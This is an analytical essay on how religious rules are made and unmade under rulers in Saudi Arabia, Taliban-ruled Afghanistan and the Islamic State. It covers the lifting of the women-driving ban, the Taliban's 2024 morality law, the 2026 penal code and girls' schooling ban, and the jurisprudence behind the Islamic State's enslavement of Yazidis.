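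Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince since 2017 and the country's effective ruler, presents his reforms as a return to the moderate Islam that Saudis practised before 1979. Ismail considers this exaggerated. The kingdom had liberalised slowly before that year, but it was already very conservative, and its clerics despised the Iranian revolution that the crown prince blames for their severity. His account lets him lift old prohibitions without admitting that he is departing from Saudi tradition.

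The religious police, formally the Committee for Promoting Virtue and Preventing Vice, had patrolled streets and shops to enforce modest dress, the separation of men and women, and closing at prayer times. A 2006 regulation required them to hand over anyone they arrested to the ordinary police. In April 2016 the cabinet took away their power to pursue and arrest people. Farouk and Brown, who date this change to 2017, report that the patrols nearly vanished and that the other restrictions loosened within a year. The committee still exists, but it now mainly hands out Qurans and runs publicity campaigns.

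In January 2017 the then grand mufti, Abdulaziz Al al-Sheikh, warned that cinemas and concerts would corrupt morals. That December the government announced that it would license cinemas, and the first opened in Riyadh in April 2018. As public concerts also multiplied, Ali al-Marri, a member of an official fatwa committee, said that Islamic scholars had always disagreed about music. He was right, but those who permitted it had been marginal within the Saudi religious establishment.

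### What clerics said about women driving

The ban on women driving began as custom, which the state enforced by refusing women licences. On 6 November 1990 about fifty women dismissed their drivers and drove through Riyadh in a convoy. Within days, as MERIP (1991) reported, the Interior Ministry made the ban official and forbade women all political activity. The timing probably mattered, because King Fahd had recently needed the senior clerics to approve his unpopular decision to invite American troops to defend the kingdom against Iraq.

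Twenty years later, the website Al-Bab (2010) described a fatwa from the Council of Senior Scholars as the main political obstacle to change, and said only a new fatwa or a royal decree could remove it. Some clerics already disagreed with the ban on women driving. Ahmed bin Baz, whose father had been grand mufti and a leading opponent of women driving, called it a general right that needed no fatwa, according to Al Arabiya's *Women driving issue needs no fatwa* (2010). But in April 2016 Abdulaziz Al al-Sheikh still described driving as "a dangerous matter that exposes women to evil". He warned that men with weak spirits might harm women drivers and that families would not know where the women were (The Express Tribune, 2016).

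King Salman lifted the ban on women driving on 26 September 2017, about two weeks after the authorities had begun arresting prominent clerics. In his order, translated in infonews.ca's *Text of Saudi king's royal decree on women driving*, he weighed the benefits of allowing women to drive against the harms of forbidding it, an argument from maslaha, or public interest. He added that most of the council considered driving permissible in principle and found the objections baseless. According to Human Rights Watch (2017), this majority wanted safeguards against anything that might lead to forbidden behaviour. Arab News' *Letting women drive in Saudi Arabia 'does not conflict with Shariah'* (2017) carried the council's public statement endorsing the decision.

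According to Ismail, the grand mufti then explained his change of position by saying that Islamic law had never classed driving as a sin for women and that scholars had feared only what it might lead to. Fahad al-Majid, speaking for the council, went further and said that the council had never published a ruling on the subject and left such matters to the country's rulers. This is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2010, though the elder Bin Baz had issued his own opinion against women driving, and people may have mistaken it for the council's.

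The mufti relied on a recognised doctrine, "blocking the means", under which jurists may forbid a harmless act because it is likely to lead to a sinful one. Such a ban depends on a prediction about how people will behave, so a jurist can withdraw it without revising his reading of the Quran. But Saudi society had hardly changed in the seventeen months since the mufti's warning, so the king's decision explains the change in the scholars' prediction much better than social change does.

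Women began driving legally in June 2018. In the weeks before, the police arrested several women who had campaigned for the change, including Loujain al-Hathloul, who spent nearly three years in detention. The government wanted the reform to be a gift from the king, and it punished people who had demanded it as a right.

### Which hadith bind the state

Lifting prohibitions one at a time does not change the method that produced them. In an April 2021 television interview, reproduced in Arab News' *Full Transcript* (2021), Mohammed bin Salman proposed a general rule for deciding which hadith the state must enforce.

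He divided hadith by how many people had passed them on. A *mutawatir* hadith has many narrators at every stage, beginning with those who heard Muhammad, which makes invention or error very unlikely. He said the state must follow these, but that there are few of them. The following year he put the number at around 100, according to the Saudi Gazette. An *ahad* hadith depends on a single narrator at some point in the chain. In his view, it has less force unless a clear Quranic text and an evident worldly benefit support it. He said most hadith belong to a third group, *khabar*, in which a link in the chain is missing. The state, he said, should disregard these unless they clearly benefit people.

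The crown prince concluded from this that the state may punish a religious offence only if the Quran or a *mutawatir* hadith clearly prescribes the penalty, and must then apply it as Muhammad did. God may have forbidden other acts while leaving their punishment to the afterlife. The crown prince gave the example of a woman who confessed adultery to Muhammad, who repeatedly sent her away. The crown prince took this to mean that officials should not go looking for adulterers. The example also shows how hard the rule is to apply. He called death a clearly stipulated penalty for a married adulterer, but the Quran prescribes a hundred lashes for adultery, and the death penalty comes from hadith.

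This would free the state from enforcing a large part of traditional fiqh without changing the Quran. Khomeini had let the government override religious rules he still accepted as valid, whereas the crown prince reduced the number of rules that bind the government. He also said that no school of law is fixed, that every fatwa is specific to its time and place, and that Ibn Abd al-Wahhab himself would have objected to blind loyalty to his writings.

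Critics replied that scholars had unanimously agreed on the duty to act on authentic *ahad* hadith. One told Middle East Eye that the crown prince had attacked such hadith and then cited one himself. The crown prince had quoted Muhammad as ordering the killing of extremists, and added that anyone with an extremist approach was a criminal, even if not a terrorist. A ruler who decides which hadith count and what a "clear benefit" is can use the same method to punish as well as permit. The Wilson Center observed that the crown prince lectured as if he were the kingdom's top religious authority.

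### Codes in place of judges' opinions

The government was already reducing judges' freedom to decide what sharia requires, though the interview itself did not change the law. Saudi judges traditionally had no codes for most family, civil and criminal cases. They ruled from works of fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence) and their own reasoning, so two judges could decide similar cases differently. Many clerics opposed codification because it would replace a scholar's search for God's law with a text written by the state. Officials even avoided the ordinary Arabic word for legislation.

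The Justice Ministry first collected past judgments as models, and by 2020 the minister was treating them as binding. In February 2021 the crown prince announced four codes, covering evidence, family matters, civil transactions and discretionary punishments (those that scripture does not fix). The king issued the law of evidence at the end of 2021, the family law in March 2022 and the civil law in June 2023. The penal code for discretionary punishments had not appeared by mid-2025.

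Mohammed bin Salman defended codification on practical grounds, saying that investors would stay away if their lawyers could not understand the legal system and that the country could not attract 100 million tourists with laws nobody else recognised. The codes must also be consistent with the Quran and the Sunnah, but the government both writes them and decides whether they meet this requirement.

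Codification does not necessarily make the rules more liberal. The family law, the Personal Status Law, still requires a male guardian to conclude a woman's marriage contract and makes a wife's right to financial support depend partly on obeying her husband. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that the law codifies discrimination, facilitates abuse within marriage and leaves judges wide discretion through vague wording. A royal statute now constrains judges who want to interpret these rules more generously. But the king could also remove the rules nationwide with one decree, which was not possible while they were scattered through works of fiqh.

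### What did not loosen

Executions increased during these reforms. ADHRB's *Executions in Saudi Arabia* (2026), by a group that campaigns for human rights in the Gulf, gives a total of 338 to 345 for 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) records at least 356 in 2025, the most since monitoring began. The pace then slowed, but the authorities had executed another 211 people by 14 November 2026, according to an AFP report in CR Hoy's *Arabia Saudita ejecuta a dos hombres por "terrorismo"* (2026).

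Of the first 100 people Saudi Arabia executed in 2026, 65 had been convicted of drug offences, and 43 of those were foreigners, according to Teraz.sk's *AFP* (2026). The Quran prescribes no penalty for drug smuggling, so scripture does not explain most of these executions. The Council of Senior Scholars approved the death penalty for smuggling in 1987, and the state later wrote this into statute. In 2022 Mohammed bin Salman told *The Atlantic* that the kingdom had abolished the death penalty except for murder and for threatening many people's lives. The government had stopped executing drug offenders for almost three years, but it resumed these executions that November.

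Officials also announced in 2020 that courts would no longer sentence people to death for crimes they committed as children. But since August 2025 the state has executed five Shia men for taking part in protests when they were minors, according to the rights group Reprieve. One of them, Jawad Qureiris, had joined demonstrations at 14, and Reprieve says he confessed under torture. The Interior Ministry said he and another man had joined a foreign terrorist organisation and fired on security forces. Executions for "terrorism" fell from 40 in 2025 to 17 by mid-November 2026. The charge can also cover writing. In June 2025 the authorities executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser for terrorism and treason after seven years in prison.

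Favouring reform does not protect religious critics. Ismail found that the clerics in prison included some with progressive views on women and minorities, jailed for calling for political change, as well as conservatives who had tried to advise the crown prince. Saudis have never elected a national parliament. The king appoints all 150 members of the Shura Council, an advisory assembly, and can dissolve it under Article 68. Municipal councils had little power, and the last elections for them took place in 2015.

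### Was scripture ever the constraint?

The driving ban can be read as evidence that scripture never really constrained the Saudi state. Its highest clerics called driving by women dangerous, then permissible as soon as the king wanted them to. On this reading, rulers enforced whatever rules kept them in power, and clerics supplied the religious reasons afterwards. The drug executions also fit this reading, since the state kept a severe punishment that no verse requires.

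But the prohibitions that fell concerned things the Quran does not mention: girls' schools, television, cinemas and cars. Where the Quran is explicit, the government has moved much more cautiously. Sons still inherit twice as much as daughters, and a murder victim's family can still demand the killer's execution. The country wants 100 million tourists and so has a reason to allow alcohol, but in January 2024 it opened only one shop, in Riyadh, for non-Muslim diplomats. When the Supreme Court ended flogging as a discretionary punishment in 2020, it kept the lashes that scripture prescribes. Public opinion may explain some of this caution, since many Saudis would object to open drinking whatever the government thought. Even so, opponents of a change have a much stronger argument when they can cite a clear verse than when they rely on a cleric's prediction about women drivers.

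Explicit scripture has not always prevented change in Saudi Arabia. The Quran condemns *riba*, which most jurists take to include bank interest, but Saudi banks have long charged interest under the name of commission, and a special committee hears their disputes outside the sharia courts. In 1962 the kingdom abolished slavery, which the Quran regulates but does not forbid. Explicit scripture seems to make a rule harder to change, but a ruler may still change it if the economic or diplomatic benefit is large enough.

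### A ruler above the clergy

Another explanation is that the rules changed only because a ruler stood above the clergy and gained from changing them. In support of this, each of the main reversals began with a decision by the palace, and the reversals served its interests. Women who drive can take jobs more easily and need not pay a chauffeur, and cinemas keep in the country money that Saudis used to spend abroad. RANE (2018) treated the changes to religious life as part of the kingdom's economic strategy. Weakening the clergy also removed a possible rival to a young crown prince who was concentrating power in his own hands.

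But "only" is too strong. Women had campaigned against the driving ban since 1990 and suffered greatly for it, and reformist clerics had supplied arguments that the king could later use. In most other Muslim countries, women did not need an absolute monarch to let them drive, because clerics had never stopped them. A powerful ruler mattered so much in Saudi Arabia because the state had given clerics of one school control over the courts and education, and had closed off other routes to reform, such as elections and an independent press.

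A ruler who stands above the clergy can also use that authority to tighten religious rules. King Khalid had the same authority in 1979 and gained from stricter rules. Iran's Leader can override religious law too, but he holds office as a jurist, so abandoning a prominent religious rule could undermine his own claim to govern. The Saudi monarchy can also base its claim on national pride and prosperity, so it can risk disappointing its clerics more often. In 2022 it introduced Founding Day, a holiday that dates the first Saudi state to 1727, before the alliance with Ibn Abd al-Wahhab, and school history books now give him a smaller role.

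Some of the changes would now be hard to undo, because millions of women have organised their work and family lives around them. But the legal safeguards are weak, and Farouk and Brown judged that the reforms of religious institutions could be reversed. The clergy have kept most of their doctrine. In 2023 Saleh al-Maghamsi, a preacher close to the crown prince, called for a new school of Islamic law, and the Council of Senior Scholars rejected the idea. King Salman restored al-Shethri, the cleric whom Abdullah had dismissed over the mixed university. A later king could bring back the old prohibitions by decree alone, and he could find senior scholars who had defended them before.

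## Afghanistan: the Taliban emir's decrees

In Afghanistan, a cleric holds all the powers of the state. The Taliban, a movement of Sunni clerics and their students, governed most of the country from 1996 until the American-led invasion of 2001 and retook it in August 2021. Their emir, Hibatullah Akhundzada, is a scholar of Islamic law who rarely leaves the southern city of Kandahar or appears in public. His decrees are the highest law, and no parliament or court can overrule him. Unlike Iran's Leader, he governs without a written constitution.

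### A chief justice's theory of the state

The fullest account of Taliban doctrine is a book in Arabic, *The Islamic Emirate and its System of Governance*, by the movement's chief justice, Abdul Hakim Haqqani. He wrote it while hiding in Quetta, Pakistan, during the war against the American-backed republic, and it came out in 2022 with a foreword by the emir. John Butt (2023) reviewed it in *A Taleban Theory of State*. He is something of an insider, a journalist who converted to Islam and graduated from Deoband, the Indian seminary whose offshoots in Pakistan trained Haqqani and many other Taliban leaders.

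Haqqani wants a "government of guidance", which applies God's law and does not pursue wealth. He considers it apostasy to make laws other than God's, and says Muslims must withdraw their allegiance from a ruler who does so. Butt finds this rash, since anyone who thought the Taliban were applying Islamic law incompletely could use the argument against them. Haqqani also says the best leader combines religious and political authority. Butt knows of no Sunni precedent for this, though the scholar Usman dan Fodio, who founded the Sokoto caliphate in West Africa in 1804, is a plausible one.

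Haqqani admits that the Quran and the Prophet's example give no clear instruction on how to choose such a leader. He turns to the first four caliphs, who each took office in a different way, and concludes from their cases that a small elite, "those who bind and loosen", should choose the emir, and that the public then pledges to obey him. Women have no part in the choice. A consultative council may work out rules on matters that scripture leaves unclear, but Haqqani reports two opinions on whether its decisions bind the emir and does not choose between them.

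He does call for a constitution, an independent judiciary and separate branches of government, none of which the Taliban have established. They had drafted a constitution before 2021 but did not adopt it when they returned to power. According to ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, the justice minister reportedly told China's ambassador that the monarchy's 1964 constitution applied wherever it did not violate sharia. The remark seems to have been informal, and it has had little visible effect on how the emir governs.

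### How the emir makes law

The Justice Ministry described the official procedure for making laws in a January 2026 statement, which Amnesty International (2026) summarises. Delegations of clerics draft each law with the ministries concerned, the Supreme Court and the emir's office. They rely on the Quran, the Sunnah and the books of the Hanafi school, the Sunni school of law that most Afghans follow. The emir then signs the law. He has also appointed provincial councils of clerics, which watch over local officials and answer to him.

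Larger gatherings of clerics mostly endorse decisions the emir has already made. More than 3,000 clerics and elders met in Kabul in the summer of 2022 and pledged loyalty to him. Rahmati (2026) reported in *Kabul University Closes for Meeting on Taliban Leader's Decrees* that the university suspended classes for five days in November 2026 so that religious scholars could hold a conference on his decrees.

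Taliban rule also draws on custom. The Indian legal publication Supreme Court Observer describes a system with the emir's orders at the top, Hanafi jurisprudence as the framework for interpreting them, and Pashtunwali, the honour code of the Pashtuns, shaping everyday government. Most Taliban leaders are Pashtuns, but they do not always side with Pashtun custom. Haqqani accepts custom only where it does not contradict sharia. In December 2021 the emir decreed that nobody could force an adult woman to marry. According to the website Afghan Paper, a law of August 2026 on what preachers must teach repeats this rule and also forbids families to hand over a woman to settle a feud, an old practice in parts of the country.

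Jurisprudence has protected girls much less. An April 2026 decree on the separation of spouses lets a girl whose family married her off as a child seek a separation when she reaches puberty, as classical Hanafi law does. Prokerala's *Taliban decree erodes rights of women and girls* (2026) reports a warning from UN experts that the decree seems to accept child marriage and makes it extremely hard for women and girls to leave abusive husbands.

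Obedience to the emir is a religious duty in Taliban teaching. In July 2026 the higher education minister, Neda Mohammad Nadeem, said that this duty extends to all matters (Ariana News, *Higher Education Minister says obedience to legitimate Islamic leader required*, 2026). The law for preachers directs them to teach that people must obey an emir even if his own conduct is not good. But Haqqani acknowledges a limit in his book, citing several hadith according to which a Muslim owes a ruler no obedience when the ruler commands a sin.

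### The morality law of 2024

In July 2024 the emir signed a law on the propagation of virtue and the prevention of vice. *Study on the so-called “Law on the Promotion of Virtue”*, which Richard Bennett wrote as the UN's special rapporteur on Afghanistan, found that the law consolidated many decrees and policies that the Taliban had imposed since 2021. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation that specialises in the country, provides an English text in *The Propagation of Virtue and Prevention of Vice Law* (2024).

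Article 13 requires a woman to cover her whole body, and to cover her face to prevent *fitna*, disorder that may lead to sin. She must not let others hear her sing or recite aloud in a gathering. If she leaves home for an urgent need, she must hide her voice as well as her face and body. The rule on faces, like the Saudi clerics' case against women driving, is justified by a predicted harm, so a later emir could withdraw it fairly easily.

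The law also controls men closely. They must pray in congregation, grow their beards at least a fist long and avoid neckties. Drivers may not play music or carry a woman travelling without a close male relative. Nobody may make pictures or videos of living things on a phone or computer, and news organisations may not publish such images. The law also forbids befriending non-Muslims, celebrating the Persian new year and playing gambling games with eggs or walnuts.

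Inspectors from a dedicated ministry enforce these rules. They are supposed to start with advice and a reminder of God's displeasure, then move on to harsh words, a fine and up to three days in detention. They send people who persist to court, including those who repeatedly miss prayers without an excuse. The law requires inspectors to speak gently and not to pry into private sins. But it lets them impose any punishment they consider appropriate, except those that only a court may order. The head of UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, objected to this discretion in particular.

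Enforcement was uneven at first. AFP reported in *Taliban imposing 'vice and virtue' Afghanistan rules* (The News, 2024) that within weeks inspectors were applying some parts of the law and ignoring others, while Afghans policed their own behaviour to avoid trouble.

### The penal code of 2026

The emir signed a penal code in early January 2026 and sent it to the courts without announcing it. Someone in the government leaked it to the Afghan human rights group Rawadari, which published it on 21 January. Article 1 defines "principles and laws" as those the emir has approved, according to the translation that Afghanistan Analysts Network published as *Penal Code for Courts* (2026).

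Most of the code's 119 articles deal with discretionary punishments. Article 4 lets the emir waive these for offences that affect only the rights of God. But he may not waive a fixed punishment, such as the one for sex outside marriage, once the offence has been proved in court. The clerics who drafted the code therefore accept that scripture binds him, but only for a short list of crimes.

The code's other penalties suggest his government's priorities. A husband who beats his wife badly enough to break a bone, draw blood or leave bruises faces 15 days in prison, if she can convince a judge. Making animals fight is punishable by five months in prison, and insulting the emir by a year in prison and 39 lashes. Kate Clark, in *Inside the Islamic Emirate's Penal Code*, concludes that the code is largely about protecting and centralising power.

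Article 9 of the code varies punishment by social class. A judge merely tells a religious scholar that he has heard of the offence, but may have a lower-class offender beaten. The code, which also mentions slaves in passing, justifies these classes in a footnote citing a well-known work of Hanafi law. The Taliban have thus enacted a rule that jurists wrote for a society that no longer exists. Butt, a scholar from the Taliban's own tradition who translated the code, objects that the Quran plainly ranks people only by their piety.

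Religious minorities are most at risk from the code's vague terms. The code classes people whose beliefs differ from mainstream Sunni beliefs as "innovators", and Article 14 lets a judge, with the emir's permission, execute innovators who try to win others over. Article 26 allows a two-year prison sentence for an Afghan who abandons the Hanafi school. The Taliban's spokesman, Zabiullah Mujahid, said the provisions on innovators applied only to Sunnis who had left their own path, not to Shia Muslims or followers of other established faiths, but the text does not include this exemption.

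Article 19 probably has the widest reach. If the emir forbids something that sharia permits, anyone who does it can go to prison for a month. Butt calls this a usurpation of God's authority. He cites a Quranic verse (9:31) that accuses Christians of taking their priests and monks as lords, and a hadith that explains that they did so by letting their clergy forbid what God allowed. Many Hanafi jurists, however, accepted that a ruler could restrict permissible acts if this served the public, and a footnote in the code argues that God commanded obedience to rulers. But the code does not require the emir's prohibitions to serve the public.

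In January the Justice Ministry answered critics by saying that any objection to the emirate's laws is an objection to sharia, and therefore a crime. This fits poorly with Haqqani's book, which promises freedom of speech and recalls a woman publicly correcting the caliph Umar on a point of Quranic law. The government has since banned protests. In September 2026 it defended the ban as Islamic, arguing that people could bring their concerns to the authorities instead (The New Indian Express' *Taliban government defends ban on protest, citing Islamic law* (2026)).

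The code also departs from the morality law that the same emir signed 18 months earlier, which suggests that he finds it easy to revise religious rules when he wants to. The 2024 law let inspectors impose fines, which the code rejects as a discretionary punishment. Article 4 of the code also allows any Muslim who sees certain sins to punish the sinner on the spot, whereas the earlier law left enforcement to the inspectors.

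### What returned from the 1990s

The ban on television has softened more than any other rule from the first emirate. In the 1990s the Taliban closed the national station and smashed television sets. Today they run a state channel and give interviews to private ones, though women presenters must cover their faces. The change began during the insurgency, when the movement needed propaganda. Gopal and Strick van Linschoten (2017), in *Ideology in the Afghan Taleban*, argue that the demands of war led the leadership to embrace film and photography, which it had once forbidden.

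The Taliban also relaxed their rule on images and then tightened it again. After 2021 their fighters happily posed for photographs, but since the 2024 law the morality ministry has extended the ban on pictures of living things province by province. Some local television stations have closed or switched to audio only. Officials in Kabul still appear on camera, in violation of the government's own law.

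The first emir, Mullah Omar, was also inconsistent about images. In 1999 he ordered officials to protect the two giant Buddhas carved into a cliff at Bamiyan, but in 2001 he had them blown up on the grounds that they were idols. Since 2021 the Taliban have guarded the empty niches and sold tickets to visitors.

The Taliban are as hostile to music as they were in the 1990s. They again allow religious chants without instruments, but the morality police have burned confiscated guitars and drums in public. The Taliban have also made beards compulsory for men again.

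Public punishments, which in the 1990s included executions and amputations before crowds in Kabul's football stadium, came back more slowly. The new government held back from them for more than a year, until the emir told judges in November 2022 to apply Islamic law's fixed punishments and retaliation for murder. The following month a murdered man's father shot the killer in front of a crowd in the western province of Farah. By the end of 2025 the Taliban had publicly executed about a dozen men. Floggings have been far more common than executions, and few amputations have been confirmed.

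Young girls have more access to school than they did in the 1990s, but the Taliban have tightened limits on female education since 2021. The first emirate closed girls' schools in the cities but tolerated some classes in homes and villages. The present one lets girls attend school up to the sixth grade. It initially allowed women to study at university in separate classes, then barred them in December 2022. Two years later it closed the courses that trained midwives and nurses.

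The emir has become much more powerful. Clark notes that Mullah Omar never controlled the whole country and thought of himself as a fairly junior scholar. Akhundzada took over a functioning state at peace, and he is confident enough in his learning to sign laws as a sheikh of Quran and hadith.

### The ban on girls' secondary schooling

In March 2022 the Education Ministry announced that girls' secondary schools would reopen. Pupils arrived on the morning of 23 March, but within hours their teachers sent them home on orders from the leadership in Kandahar. The ministry said the schools would stay closed until it had a plan that accorded with sharia and Afghan tradition, and it mentioned uniforms. Officials have described the closure as temporary ever since. By this August it had affected 2.4 million girls, according to Dunya News' *Taliban have barred 2.4 million girls from school since 2021*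 (2026).

The Taliban have never produced a detailed argument that the Quran or hadith forbids girls to study. Clark writes that they have not tried to argue that girls' education is contrary to sharia. When Nadeem closed the universities to women, he complained of mixed classes, improper dress and unsuitable subjects. These objections concern how women were studying, and separate buildings and a new curriculum could meet them.

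Haqqani's book follows the same pattern. He accepts that women must learn whatever their religion requires of them, and quotes a fourteenth-century jurist who held that a wife may leave home to study without her husband's permission if he will neither teach her nor let her go. But Haqqani applies this to religious education, and girls' madrasas (religious schools) have stayed open. He distrusts modern subjects for boys as well, and blames them for the atheism of earlier Afghan governments. He does not settle whether girls need to learn modern subjects urgently enough to justify leaving the house, and the rest of the chapter covers how they should dress and behave if they go out to study.

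Butt answers Haqqani by arguing from premises Haqqani accepts. If women must run households, they need arithmetic to keep accounts. The Taliban also accept that women should work in health care, which nobody can learn from scripture alone. Deoband's founders did not share Haqqani's hostility to science. In 1869 they shortened their course from ten years to six, partly so that graduates would still be young enough to study modern subjects elsewhere.

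Leading Muslim authorities abroad have condemned the Taliban's education ban, which has no equivalent in any other Muslim-majority country. Ahmed al-Tayeb, grand imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, the best-known centre of Sunni learning, said in December 2022 that barring women from university contradicted sharia. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which represents 57 states, has repeatedly asked the Taliban to reverse the policy. In January 2025 scholars and ministers from across the Muslim world met in Islamabad to support girls' education, but the Taliban did not attend.

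Some of the clearest dissent has come from inside the government. Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, then deputy foreign minister, told a madrasa audience that same month that the ban had no religious justification and was unjust to 20 million people. He left for the United Arab Emirates soon afterwards. According to press reports, the emir had ordered his arrest, though Stanikzai said he was travelling for his health. Sirajuddin Haqqani, the interior minister and no relation of the chief justice, had complained publicly in 2023 that power was being monopolised, without naming the emir.

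The emir has put loyalists in charge of education. In September 2022 he replaced the education minister who had announced the reopening of girls' secondary schools with a cleric from Kandahar. A month later he removed the higher education minister, who had let women study in separate classes, and appointed Neda Mohammad Nadeem. The Taliban have also jailed critics outside the government. Matiullah Wesa, who had travelled the country for years to promote schooling, spent seven months in prison in 2023.

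The penal code gives the emir more ways to silence such people. Rawadari's *Press Release Regarding the Implications of the “Criminal Procedure Code for Courts”* (2026) says Article 19 penalises criticism of the schooling ban, though in the English translation the article punishes only disobedience. But Article 17 allows two years in prison for anyone who deliberately rejects the verdict of Islamic scholars, and under Article 20 an official who disobeys the emir's orders loses his post.

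On 8 July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Akhundzada and Abdul Hakim Haqqani. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men had committed the crime against humanity of persecution on gender grounds, partly by depriving girls and women of education. They made the same finding for persecution on political grounds, against people the Taliban saw as allies of girls and women. The Taliban said they did not recognise the court and called the warrants an expression of hostility to Islam. The court has no police force, so the two men are safe from arrest while they stay in Afghanistan.

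### Scripture or one man's veto

The history of the ban suggests that the main obstacle is the emir. His ministry was ready to open the schools, and the order to stop came from Kandahar. Others in the Taliban read the same Quran but took a different position on girls' education. During the insurgency, some local commanders allowed girls' schools in areas they controlled, and the movement's negotiators told foreign governments that women would have a right to education under Islam.

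The emir could not keep girls' schools closed if his officials refused to obey him. Some senior clerics, apparently including the chief justice, and some rural families agree with him. Many other officials seem to obey because they believe they must or fear that a split would destroy the movement. Officials have defied him at least once. In late September 2025 the government cut off internet and telephone service across Afghanistan, which stopped banks and flights. Service returned after about two days, and by several accounts ministers in Kabul restored it against the emir's wishes. They have not taken that risk to reopen girls' schools, whose closure does not threaten the government's daily work.

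Scripture supports the ban on girls' schooling only indirectly, through the duty of obedience, and that support depends on how jurists classify schooling. If studying mathematics is merely permissible for a girl, then on the Taliban's theory the emir may forbid it and Muslims must comply. If it is a religious duty, the emir is commanding a sin, and under the hadith that Haqqani himself quotes, nobody should obey him. Many scholars abroad consider it a duty, often citing a hadith that obliges every Muslim to seek knowledge. A Taliban official who agreed with them publicly would be denying the emir's right to his obedience, which is much more serious than disagreeing about schools.

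The emir could end the ban with one decree, and so could a successor who disagreed with him. Taliban law sets no date for choosing a successor. In early December 2026 Akhundzada was still meeting the heads of religious seminaries in Kandahar, according to Afghan Islamic Press' *Each step for religious development is jihad* (2026). When he dies, senior clerics and commanders will probably choose his successor, and many of them owe him their positions. The ban of the 1990s ended only because an invasion removed the government that had imposed it.

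## The Islamic State and the return of slavery

The Taliban restored most of their old rules after only twenty years out of power. Slavery is a harder test of whether a religious rule disappears once societies stop applying it. Every Muslim country had abolished slavery by 1981, and most Muslims considered the matter closed. In August 2014 the Islamic State, which claimed to rule all Muslims, began selling captured women and children under rules it took from medieval legal texts.

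### What classical law allowed

Classical Islamic law accepted slavery, as Christian churches, including the Catholic Church, did for most of their history. About thirty of the Quran's more than 6,000 verses mention slaves. Several urge believers to free them or require it as penance for a sin. The only verse that jurists cited for enslaving a free person concerns prisoners of war (47:4), and it tells Muslims to release them as a favour or for ransom. In a talk on his book about Islam and abolition, Haroon Bashir (2025) explained that classical commentators used hadith to add enslavement and execution to these two choices.

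All four Sunni schools let the Muslim commander choose among these options. The only other lawful source of slaves was birth to an enslaved mother. The historian William Clarence-Smith notes in *Islam and Slavery* that sharia forbade people to sell their children or themselves, or to enslave anyone for debt or crime, although custom often allowed these practices. Free Muslims and peaceful non-Muslim subjects could not be enslaved either. But a captive who converted after enslavement remained a slave, and a man could have sex with a woman he owned whether or not she consented.

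The law also offered ways out of slavery. An owner could agree to let a slave buy freedom, or promise that the slave would be freed when the owner died. If a woman bore her owner's child, the child was free and she became free when he died. Al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi jurist, considered a case in which an enslaved Muslim and a free unbeliever claimed the same child. He gave the child to the unbeliever, because the child could still convert to Islam later but might never escape slavery. Abolitionists later cited rulings like this one. Their opponents also appealed to the merit of freeing slaves, and one argued that abolition would deprive future Muslims of the chance to earn it.

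### How Muslim states abolished slavery

Ahmad Bey of Tunis was one of the first Muslim rulers to ban slavery, in 1846. The Ottoman Empire restricted the trade in stages. Rumours of a ban set off a revolt in Mecca in 1855, and when the government outlawed the African slave trade in 1857, it exempted the region around the city. According to Clarence-Smith, colonial governments, the Muslim rulers they controlled and secular Muslim politicians pushed through the laws against slavery. But foreign pressure does not fully explain abolition. MuslimMatters points out that Abd al-Qadir Kan, a Muslim scholar-king in Senegal, banned French slave trading in his realm in the 1780s. Colonial powers also sometimes protected slavery where they profited from it. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962, Oman in 1970 and Mauritania in 1981.

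Some defenders of abolition argued that existing slavery did not meet the doctrine's conditions, without disputing the doctrine itself. Ahmad Bey said that owners were not treating slaves as well as Islam required. The Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Nasiri went much further, arguing that no war since the time of Muhammad's companions had been a holy war, so nobody had lawfully captured a slave since then. Because nobody could prove that a living slave descended from those early captives, he concluded that owners should free all their slaves. The Saudi decree of 1962 also said that slavery in its day did not meet many of sharia's conditions. Such arguments fail if a later ruler persuades people that his own war meets the conditions.

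A ruler may also forbid something that sharia merely permits, and Article 19 of the Taliban's penal code gives their emir this power. On this view, God allowed slavery but never commanded it, so a government can ban it for the public good. The Saudi and Mauritanian governments both promised to compensate owners, which implied that the slaves had been lawful property, though Britain had also promised compensation in 1833. Mauritania did not make slave-owning a crime until 2007.

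A similar argument relies on treaties, since Muslims must keep their agreements and Muslim states have signed conventions against slavery. In 2015 Taqi Usmani, a leading Pakistani jurist of the Deobandi school, wrote that taking slaves was still permissible in Islam, within limits, and that the opposite view violated consensus. He nevertheless held that Muslims should not practise slavery, because of the international pact against it. By this reasoning, the prohibition would end if the pact ended.

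Reformers wanted a prohibition that did not depend on rulers or treaties. In the 1870s the Indian writer Sayyid Ahmad Khan argued that the Quran had abolished slavery outright, since verse 47:4 allows captives only to be released or ransomed, and that jurists had misread it ever since. Muhammad Abduh, who became grand mufti of Egypt in 1899, thought abolition was meant to be gradual. He argued that Islam had restricted the taking of new slaves and encouraged believers to free those they already had, so slavery would have died out if despotic rulers had not abused the law.

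Abduh's argument became much more popular than Khan's, and Bashir considers it the dominant view among Muslims today. It was also easier for the clergy to accept, because Abduh told them that their own tradition had always favoured abolition, while Khan told them they had been wrong for centuries. Its weakness is that classical scholars constantly praised the freeing of slaves but, as Bashir notes, never explicitly named abolition as the goal.

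### The revival at Sinjar

On 3 August 2014, Islamic State fighters attacked Sinjar, the region of northern Iraq where most of the world's Yazidis lived. The Yazidis have their own ancient religion, and their neighbours have often falsely accused them of worshipping the devil.

The Islamic State explained its treatment of the Yazidis in October 2014 in "The Revival of Slavery Before the Hour", an article in its English-language magazine *Dabiq*. Before attacking them, the group had assigned students of Islamic law to find out how jurists would classify the Yazidis. Christians and Jews could keep their religion if they paid a tax. If the Yazidis were Muslims who had abandoned Islam, most jurists would forbid enslaving the women, who would instead have to repent or die. The students decided that the Yazidis had always been pagans, so the group offered them no tax and enslaved the women and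 children. It took one fifth of the captives for the state, the share of war booty that the Quran sets aside, and divided the rest among the fighters who had taken part.

*Dabiq* also argued that anyone who denied or mocked this practice was denying the Quran and had therefore left Islam. It treated the return of slavery as a sign that Judgment Day and a great final battle were near. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad says that one such sign is that "the slave girl gives birth to her master". Medieval scholars sometimes looked for a figurative meaning, because slavery was too common in their time to be a sign of anything. The magazine argued that the literal meaning became much more plausible after slavery had disappeared and come back. Brookings' *Satan's slaves* adds that the group celebrated slavery as a major step towards restoring Islamic law in full.

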